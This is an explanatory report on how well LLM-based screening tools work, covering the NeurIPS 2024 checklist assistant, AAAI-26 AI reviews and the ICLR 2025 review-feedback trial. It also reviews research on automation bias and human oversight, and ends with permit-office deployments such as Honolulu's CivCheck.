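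### The NeurIPS 2024 Checklist Assistant

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions to each paper. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer. Some questions are about whether the paper includes certain information, such as the computing resources used for each experiment. Others require judgement, such as whether every proof is complete and correct. In 2024, authors could have a tool review their answers before they submitted the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool worked and how authors responded.

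A parser converted the PDF to text, and the tool then made a separate call to GPT-4 for each question. Each call contained the question and its official guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the paper with its appendices. If a paper was longer than 15,000 words, the tool used only the first 15,000 and warned the author. It ignored figures and anything behind a link. The parser also had the usual trouble extracting some text, such as section titles and merged letters like "fi".

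GPT-4 returned written comments and a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor improvements or 0 for critical issues. The developers worried that GPT-4 would be too harsh, so they told it to use 0 sparingly. They also displayed 0 and 0.5 in orange, as "needs improvement", and only 1 in green, so an author couldn't tell from the colour whether a problem was critical or minor. Reviewers and conference organisers never saw the results.

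Authors made 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 different papers. Every submission received at least 8 orange marks out of 15, and more than half received 12 or 13. Each answer usually contained four to six points, or 60 to 90 per paper. Because most questions were marked orange on nearly every paper, the colour gave authors little help in deciding what to fix first.

In one published example, the author of a paper without any theory had answered "not applicable" to the question about proofs. GPT-4's feedback confirmed that this was accurate but still suggested outlining the assumptions behind the paper's statistical models. GPT-4 had answered most of the closed checklist questions in Liu and Shah's earlier test correctly, so the prompt may be partly responsible. It included an instruction to provide suggestions for improvement, and a model given that instruction will usually produce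 some.

### What authors said and what they changed

Everyone who registered for the Checklist Assistant had to complete a survey first, which produced 539 responses. A second survey, after use, was optional and drew 78 responses from 63 people. Over 70 percent of respondents found the tool useful, and about as many planned to change their paper or checklist. However, the share with a positive view of its usefulness was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first survey, which measured their expectations.

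Goldberg and colleagues report statistically significant majorities for three of the four statements in the later survey: that the feedback was useful, that it would lead to changes, and that it encouraged the author to use such tools again. They report no such majority for the remaining statement, that the feedback was accurate.

Of the 78 responses, 52 described problems. Twenty mentioned inaccuracy, usually because the tool had requested something that the author believed was already in the paper. In one case, the tool treated a thought experiment as a real one and asked for details of the set-up. In another, it took a discussion of "interpretability" as a sign that the research involved human subjects. Fourteen responses called the tool too strict, and three reported that its feedback changed between submissions although the paper and checklist had not.

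The figure of 20 out of 52 is not an error rate, because the survey did not ask about individual flags. A complaint of inaccuracy could refer to one wrong comment or to thirty. Authors with no complaints could also leave the field blank.

Thirty-five responses described specific changes. The most common change, in 14 responses, was to give a fuller justification on the checklist itself. Six authors planned to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two had found a wrong answer on their checklist.

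In 40 cases, an author submitted the same paper twice, so Goldberg and colleagues could compare the two versions. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 cases and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. The table compares the tool's verdicts on each question for the two versions.

| What the author changed on the checklist | Verdict improved | Verdict unchanged | Verdict got worse |
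|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 81% | 12% |
| The justification | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| The answer | 15% | 83% | 2% |

Even when the author had not edited the checklist entry, GPT-4's verdict changed about one time in five. Some authors may have edited the paper itself, but GPT-4's answers also vary at random. A change from orange to green is therefore weak evidence that the author fixed anything.

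A revision after a flag does not prove that the flag was right. An author may add a sentence in response to a false flag because doing so takes little effort and a human reviewer might overlook the same passage. The author whose paper discussed "interpretability" could have added a statement that the study had no human subjects, and this would have been counted as a successful revision. Authors also revise papers unprompted before a deadline, and Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group to measure how much. The researchers also found that authors could get a more lenient result without improving the paper, which matters far more if an office relies on the result than if only the author sees it.

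Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which is newer than GPT-4, has had a warmer reception. In January 2026, it gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before the deadline of ICML, another machine-learning conference. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that in 92 percent of the 869 survey responses, people said they would use the tool again. NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered it to their own authors.

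One ICML result comes closer to measuring accuracy. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35 percent said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These respondents had presumably confirmed that the gaps were real before fixing them. But the published results do not include a count of false flags, and the tool's makers co-wrote them with the conference's programme chairs.

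Authors can be satisfied with a tool whose flags are mostly wrong. Suppose a tool raises 12 flags on a paper, of which three are correct, and the author needs five minutes to dismiss each of the others. If one correct flag prevents a rejection, the author will gladly accept the 45 wasted minutes, even though the precision is only 25 percent. Satisfaction is even less informative about missed defects, because authors can't fault the tool for missing a defect they don't know about.

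### The AAAI-26 pilot

At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under one dollar per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

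These reviews assessed scientific merit as well as matters that a fixed criterion could cover, such as whether a paper describes its data. Checking a paper against a published list can't settle whether its ideas are new or important, so the results are only partly relevant to document screening.

The system worked in stages, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model that wrote and revised the reviews:

1. Software converted each paper to Markdown, and the model received this version together with the original PDF. In early tests with the PDF alone, the model had misread equations and tables.
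2. Five separate stages examined the paper's story (its problem, claims and supporting evidence), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run short programs to check calculations in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web for related work in the significance stage.
3. The model combined the findings into a draft review, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported claims, and revised it.
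4. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or missing sections, and people inspected those it flagged.

The reviews contained almost no invented references, which are a well-known fault of language models. Software and then people checked the 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews and found only one error, a wrong venue. The check confirmed that the cited works existed, but not that they supported the points made about them.

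#### The test on planted errors

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) had announced tests on specially made papers. For the published test, Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy, producing 783 test papers. They compared the full system's reviews with reviews generated by a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review identified the inserted error, and people who checked 40 of its judgements agreed with 39.

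Two experts also examined a sample of the planted errors to decide whether a reviewer should mention them. The last column shows how many of these errors both experts considered valid.

| Type of error | Planted errors | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Valid in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
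| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The separate stages clearly helped, as separate passes did in the test on Chinese national standards. The overall sensitivity of 64 percent is harder to interpret, because more than a third of the sampled errors were too minor or too doubtful for both experts to accept. A good reviewer might leave such errors out, but the test counts each omission as a miss. The result for correctness is more reliable, since nearly all the sampled errors of that type were valid, but the system still missed about a quarter of correctness errors.

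The dedicated stage found 53 percent of the errors of significance, but the final review mentioned only 45 percent. When the model compiled the review, it dropped some of the errors it had found or described them too vaguely. An office that builds a tool in several stages can check for this by comparing the intermediate findings with the final report.

The published results give only the share of planted errors found, not the number of false flags, so a system that criticised almost everything could have scored just as well.

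#### The survey

AAAI invited authors and programme committee members, including the human reviewers, to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews on identifying technical errors, 0.61 higher on raising points that the respondent had not considered, and 0.48 higher on thoroughness. AI reviews did worse on overemphasising minor issues, by 0.38 points, and on making technical errors of their own, by 0.22.

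These overall differences are flawed because authors supplied 65 percent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 percent of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also calculating the differences separately for the two groups. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members.

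Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI system, and only human reviewers gave scores. Some authors may have marked down a human review because they disliked its score. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Overall, 54 percent of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Fourteen percent said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

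#### Reported faults

Respondents' written comments most often criticised the reviews for judging a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Respondents also complained that the reviews dwelt on minor issues and were too long, which made more work for readers. Some reviews contained factual errors, including misread equations and tables, even though the model had received each paper in two formats.

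Biswas and colleagues think a stricter limit would easily fix excessive length, while ranking problems by importance is still a subject of research. But a tool that can't rank its findings may meet that limit by cutting important ones. Severity levels set in advance, which suit a permit office, would help little here, because the importance of a weakness in a research paper depends on what the paper claims.

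### The ICLR 2025 trial

At ICLR 2025, also a machine-learning conference, the tool commented on the human reviews instead of the papers, looking for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* Before reviewing began, they randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected no reviews for feedback in one group, a random half in another and all reviews in the third, which gave 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls.

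The tool started an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. It used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, in five roles. Two drafted comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were inaccurate, unclear or trivial, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

Before posting feedback, the system also used a language model to run four tests on it. The feedback had to make a constructive suggestion, address the reviewer, add something to what the reviewer had written, and follow the required format. If the feedback failed, the system generated a new version, and if that failed too, it posted nothing. This second failure left 829 reviews without feedback.

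None of the four tests compared the feedback with the paper, so its accuracy depended on the earlier steps. Thakkar and colleagues had told the model to report a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it, so the tool rarely reported any. Most of its comments were requests for more detail, which can be unnecessary but are seldom factually wrong. The developers had accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false flags, which was sensible because the tool gave unsolicited advice to volunteers.

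Another 2,692 selected reviews received no feedback because the tool found nothing to improve. Together with the failed tests, this left 16 percent of the selected reviews without feedback. (Thakkar and colleagues put the figure at just under 8 percent, which is the share of all reviews, including the controls.)

Reviewers updated 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4 percent of the controls. The first figure excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't receive it, so the comparison doesn't quite match the randomly assigned groups. Even if reviewers updated none of the excluded reviews, the rate for the whole selected group would be 5,031 out of 22,467, or 22.4 percent. That is still 13 percentage points higher than the controls, a difference far too large to be chance.

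The effect on length was small. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than the controls. Updated reviews grew by 80 words, but this doesn't measure the effect of feedback, because reviewers who choose to update may differ from the rest. For example, reviewers who submitted early updated more often.

Reviewers adopted about 12,200 of the tool's nearly 70,000 comments, according to an estimate made with a language model. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews before and after revision, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. The sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60 percent of the comments they received, so it probably shows the feedback at its best. The revised versions were presumably also longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which length strongly biased people's ratings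 of reviews.

Authors wrote 6 percent longer replies when the tool had been assigned to comment on their reviewer's work. The reviews may have given them more to respond to, or answering may have taken more effort. The acceptance rate was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### What each design can establish

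For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separately surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers, recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the tool's usefulness 4.24 on average, not significantly different from neutral. Yet 57 percent said they had revised a review after receiving feedback. This is more than twice the rate in the trial, which shows how much the result depends on who answers and what they count as a revision.

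People who revised may have been more willing to take part in the survey, or may have remembered small edits that the trial did not count. The unit also differs, because the survey counted people and the trial counted reviews. If a reviewer receives feedback on three reviews and has a 26.6 percent chance of updating each, independently of the others, the chance of updating at least one is

1 − 0.734³ = 0.60

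or 60 percent. The two results could therefore both be correct.

Small voluntary surveys can't establish how common an error is among all users, but they are still good for finding kinds of error that the developers did not expect. A survey doesn't need a random sample to show that a tool can mistake a thought experiment for a real one. Chen and colleagues also collected reasons for ignoring the feedback. One reviewer said that the tool had failed to recognise the action the reviewer had already suggested and had proposed others that didn't help.

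Every paper in full review at AAAI-26 received an AI review, whether or not its authors wanted one. This removed one source of bias present at NeurIPS in 2024, where only authors interested enough to register used the tool. The AAAI survey was still voluntary, and authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5 percent of the papers. Because no paper went without an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

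Random assignment solves that problem, since the groups differ only by chance and by the feedback. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly selected about half of 31,020 preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review) and emailed their authors a link to AI feedback in 2024. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55 percent more revised versions than the control group. The absolute effect was modest, at 0.005 extra revisions per paper, or one for every 200 papers.

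The calculation includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But the control group received no email, and the email may have prompted some revisions just by reminding authors about their paper. The researchers found signs of more substantive changes among authors who received feedback, which suggests that at least some used it, but they describe this analysis as exploratory.

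At ICLR, the control group received no message, and a generic request to reread the review might have produced some of the same updates. A third group given only that request would show how much the content of the feedback contributed.

NeurIPS has designed a randomised experiment for 2026 that compares reviews written without AI, with open-ended access to a language model, and with more structured guidance on using it. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, will assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. This avoids a weakness of the AAAI survey, whose respondents could see which review came from the AI system. But only reviewers and authors who consent will take part, so the results may not apply to others.

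None of these designs measures how often a tool's flags are correct unless someone also checks the flags against the documents. Experts could have estimated the share of correct comments at ICLR to within about 5 percentage points by checking a random sample of only 400 of the nearly 70,000. An office that tries out a tool can check a sample of the tool's flags in the same way, but it would still need to plant defects in documents to measure how often the tool misses them.

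## Experiments on how people use automated advice

A screening report changes how a human reviewer reads the document, so testing the reviewer and the tool separately doesn't show how well they will perform together. Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before language models existed, and later experiments cover medical images, company reports and many other materials. Few of these experiments involve checklists, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

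### Acting on a false flag and trusting silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, for example by returning a sound plan because of a false flag. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a defect because the tool did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both kinds of error and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when other work competes for attention.

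In experiments, both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. An office that only tells its staff to check the tool's output carefully is therefore unlikely to see much improvement.

People can also rely on a tool too little. False alarms often lead them to disregard it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research before testing language models that use other software.

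### Rare defects

People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. Observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, partly because they stopped searching sooner.

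The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of cases, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in less than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

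As a screening tool improves, defects become rarer among the items it leaves unflagged, and reviewers find it harder to stay alert for them. In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, 5 percent of all criteria were unmet, but only 0.6 percent of the unflagged ones (5 of 860) were. Those defects are even rarer than the tools that participants searched for in Wolfe and colleagues' hardest condition.

These experiments used pictures and quick decisions, so their percentages don't transfer directly to documents. A checklist also directs the reviewer to one requirement at a time, which may reduce the effect. Some misses in visual search are hasty responses that people can correct when they are allowed to change their last answer, and a document reviewer can always return to an earlier page.

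### When the combination does worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

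with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is deliberately strict. It is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores tends to have been raised by chance.

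The outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the underlying studies ran the same design on several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
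| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it, while people who are bad at the task can't, so they overrule correct advice and accept incorrect advice. This hypothesis fits both rows of the table.

In tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as a reviewer does when marking a criterion as met or unmet, people using a tool performed worse than the better of the person alone and the tool alone (g = −0.27). An office usually can't let the tool decide alone, because a qualified person has to answer for the result. The comparison with people alone is therefore more relevant to such an office, and it favours using the tool.

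Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. AI agents carried out the search, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The pooled results also mix speed with accuracy, so a reviewer who worked faster but missed just as many defects would count as an improvement.

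The new analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work this way, too few for a firm answer. The researchers call the finding exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. For document screening, the finding suggests giving the tool the criteria on which it does better, such as whether an item is present, and having the reviewer judge whether the item is adequate.

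### Experiments with documents

The experiment most similar to checking a screening tool's output used tables from company reports. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people through a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with one value presented as extracted by an AI, and decided whether that value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they controlled every error. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

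Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which digits had changed, and about 77 percent of those in which the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent when they had to understand the definitions on the screen to spot the error, for instance that a figure must cover the whole company. One further value was correct, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. People who lacked the relevant knowledge therefore rejected a correct value as well as accepting wrong ones.

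Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer of the AI's values than the other participants did, including both incorrect and correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68 percent with this requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Permit offices can easily create the same imbalance. If confirming a flag takes one click but overriding it requires a seven-field record, busy reviewers will be tempted to confirm. Requiring a page reference for both decisions would make the effort more equal.

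In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the supposed AI helped or harmed overall.

Professional expertise helps protect people from wrong automated advice, but an experiment with radiologists suggests that the protection is incomplete. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists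 and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about experts. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts working on tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. The radiologists were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, so the difference in results probably depends on details such as how difficult the cases were and how much the participants trusted the system.

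Other studies have compared people and language models on the same documents without letting them work together. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 300 reports with 335 real errors, such as "left" for "right" or a conclusion that contradicted the description. The radiologists found and correctly classified between 45 and 67 percent of the errors. The language model Qwen3 did so for 96 percent, in about a tenth of the time.

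The radiologists may have overlooked fewer than half the errors, because finding an error but choosing the wrong category counted as a miss. Every report in this test contained an error, so the comparison gives no rate of false findings for the radiologists. In the hospital's full set of reports, 4.6 percent contained an error. Of the reports that Qwen3 flagged in that set, 90 percent contained one.

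An older test used planted errors. As *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* recounts, Gertz and colleagues gave GPT-4 and several radiologists 200 reports seeded with common mistakes. GPT-4 found 83 percent of the errors and senior radiologists 89 percent. The results of the four experiments can be set side by side:

| Experiment | Errors | Result with AI advice | Result without AI advice |
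|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, 2,784 online workers | Planted, in values from company reports | 31–82% caught, depending on type | Not tested |
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | Planted, in suggested ratings of mammograms | 20–46% rated correctly despite wrong advice | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues, three radiologists | Real, in written reports | Not tested | 45–67% found and classified |
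| Gertz and colleagues, radiologists | Planted, in written reports | Not tested | 80–89% found |

None of these experiments shows how many errors the same kind of reviewer finds in the same documents with and without a tool. An office needs these numbers and would probably have to measure them itself.

The evidence is weaker still for legal texts. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how carefully they check AI output. Students who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never found one. Bad experiences may have made students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to notice an invented citation.

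### Remedies

#### Assessing the document before seeing the result

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the question first. It particularly helps prevent errors of omission, because reviewers who haven't seen the AI's report can't be reassured by a lack of flags.

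In a University of Glasgow project on appraising research, a person appraises a study first, the AI appraises it independently, and the two results are then compared. Keeping the AI's appraisal independent also matters, because a model that receives the reviewer's answer may simply agree with it. This order is sensible, but showing that it works would require counting the errors that remain with and without it.

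The value of an independent first reading is easy to illustrate. Suppose a tool finds 90 percent of defects, and the reviewer confirms all its correct flags. Working without the tool's result, she would find 70 percent of the defects that the tool misses. Together they find

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97

or 97 percent. If she sees the report first and its silence lowers her own detection rate to 20 percent, the total is 92 percent. The share of defects that nobody finds rises from 3 to 8 percent, although the tool is exactly the same.

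A full reading saves no time, so an office could limit it to serious criteria or to a sample of documents. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* cites good experimental evidence that handing a task back to the person from time to time reduces complacency. Checking a sample of unflagged items by hand may therefore keep reviewers in practice, as well as measure how often the tool misses something.

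#### Quotations with locations

Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A quotation with a page number is easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning, since the reviewer can open the page and compare. It helps less when the quotation is accurate but doesn't satisfy the criterion, and it can't help with a defect the tool never mentioned.

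The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, which could reflect better explanations from newer models or other features of those experiments. Neither analysis measures the effect of quotations separately from that of other explanations.

More elaborate help is not necessarily better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. One group also received structured research guidance from GPT-4. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to usefully help people judging a system that is usually right.

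#### Displayed confidence

Many tools show the AI's confidence in each verdict as a percentage or a coloured bar. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying this confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, possibly because the figures are often unreliable. John and colleagues found frequent high-confidence errors in all the legal AI systems they tested, and a confidence display makes such errors worse.

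An office can still use tested confidence figures to choose an action for each item without showing them to reviewers.

#### Planted test errors

An office can plant known defects among the unflagged items to check whether reviewers notice them. Direct tests of this with document reviewers are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from airport security. A report by the Association for Psychological Science describes laboratory results suggesting that brief retraining might improve how screeners search for rare objects.

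Planted defects are useful even if they don't make anyone more alert, because they measure the reviewer. Suppose an office plants 20 defects and the reviewer finds 14, or 70 percent. If she also found seven real defects among the same items, the true number is probably closer to

7 / 0.70 = 10

Without the planted defects, the office would have counted only seven misses and overestimated its tool's performance. The correction is rough because, with only 20 planted defects, the reviewer's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. It also assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. An office that plants only typing errors could get a badly wrong estimate, as the gap between 82 and 31 percent in Beck and colleagues' experiment shows. The office must also remove the planted defects before it issues a decision.

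#### Limits on workload

Complacency occurs mainly when people have several tasks at once, so limiting the number of files per reviewer is a reasonable precaution. The information scientist Ben Green says in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had little time.

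In Beck and colleagues' data, the time people spent checking had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values. None of these studies tested a daily limit on cases, so an office that introduces one should compare detection rates before and after.

#### Two reviewers

A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which makes sense if everyone sees the same report. In the example above, suppose two reviewers both read the tool's report first, and each then finds 20 percent of the defects it missed. Even if their findings are independent, the total is only

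0.90 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.80²) = 0.936

or about 94 percent. A single reviewer who read the document before the report reached 97 percent.

Review by a senior colleague misses some errors even without AI. At the hospital in the radiology study, senior doctors routinely reviewed reports drafted by junior doctors, yet 4.6 percent of the reports on file contained an error detectable from the text.

The tool could also serve as the second reviewer. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested this for systematic reviews, in which two people normally extract the same data from each study and then compare results. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, they report that on 30 articles, the AI tool Elicit found 92 percent of the data that the two people had agreed on, and ChatGPT found 89 percent. This supports using a tool as one of two independent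 readers, but the study measured only the tools' output, not whether a person and a tool would catch as many of each other's errors as two people do.

### Green's objection and the reply

Governments often respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee their use. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and argues that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which research suggests people can't do reliably.

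His second point is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look acceptable without fixing it. The agency can say that a person made the decision, the vendor can say that the tool only gave advice, and the blame falls on a reviewer who had no realistic chance of catching the error. On this view, a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because without it the agency might not have adopted the tool.

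One reply is that the quality of oversight varies and can be measured. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people did better than the AI on some tasks, and on those tasks people and AI together did better than either alone. People also over-rely on advice less when they make their own decision before seeing it. Experiments with poorly designed procedures do not show that every procedure must fail.

Green's proposal is compatible with this reply. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public, democratic approval before adopting the tool. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the agency must first show that its reviewer is effective or can assume so, as many current policies allow.

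*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same gap in legal practice. A lawyer who must review an AI-drafted filing can certify that she did so, but if nobody has measured where the tool tends to fail, neither she nor the court knows whether the review was effective.

A permit office could run the necessary test before it introduces a tool. It would plant defects in copies of old plans, including some that the tool is known to miss, and randomly assign the plans to reviewers with and without the tool's report. It would need about 90 defects in each group, or 30 plans with three defects each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the reviewers' detection rate from 70 to 50 percent. The office should count the defects that the tool missed separately, because a large gain on flagged defects could hide a loss on the rest. If reviewers with the report find fewer of the missed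 defects than reviewers without it, Green's objection applies to that office, and it should change the procedure and repeat the test before relying on a reviewer's signature.

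## What deployed systems have shown

Permit offices and regulators already use AI tools routinely, but hardly any have published a test like the one above. Most of the figures measure speed, such as days to a decision or rounds of correction, and they usually come from the office that bought the tool or the company that sells it. They are still worth reading if the reader knows what the office counted and what it compared.

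### CivCheck in Honolulu

CivCheck compares building permit applications with local codes, flags missing information and guides applicants through corrections. Applicants see the flags first and can revise their plans before city staff review the application and decide. According to Hawaii Public Radio's *AI tool will be required for residential permit applications* (2026), Honolulu has used CivCheck since 2025 and made it compulsory for residential applicants from 1 September 2026. Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, the city's permitting director, likens it to TurboTax, a program that guides Americans through their tax returns.

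An incorrect flag matters more once the tool is compulsory. An applicant who doubts a flag needs a way to submit the plans anyway and explain why the flag is wrong. Without one, some people will change a sound drawing just to clear the flag.

Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reports the following averages, all from the city or from the city and CivCheck together. The first row covers only one- and two-family homes.

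| Average per application | Without CivCheck | With CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Review cycles | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Corrections | 23.5 | 7.7 |
| Days in the permitting process | 73 | 32.5 |

In a review cycle, a planner examines the application, sends it back for corrections and reviews the new version. Having two fewer cycles benefits an applicant, whatever the cause. But the applicants who used CivCheck may have differed from those who didn't. For example, if experienced applicants averaged 5 corrections, beginners averaged 25 and the tool had no effect, a group of users that was 85 percent experienced would average 8 corrections, and a group of non-users that was 10 percent experienced would average 23. Those averages are close to Honolulu's result, but they require a very uneven split, so differences in experience probably explain only part of the gap.

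The fall in corrections is also ambiguous because the number of corrections depends on how carefully the planner checks as well as on how many defects the plans contain. Suppose a typical application starts with 30 defects, and a planner finds 24 and misses 6. With the tool, the applicant might fix 20 in advance, leaving 10, of which an equally careful planner finds 8 and misses 2. Or the applicant might fix only 14, and the planner, reassured that the software has already checked the plans, finds just half of the remaining 16. The city records 8 corrections in both cases, but in the second, 8 defects get through, compared with 6 before the city had the tool. A second planner could distinguish these cases by rechecking some of the plans without knowing whether the applicant had used CivCheck.

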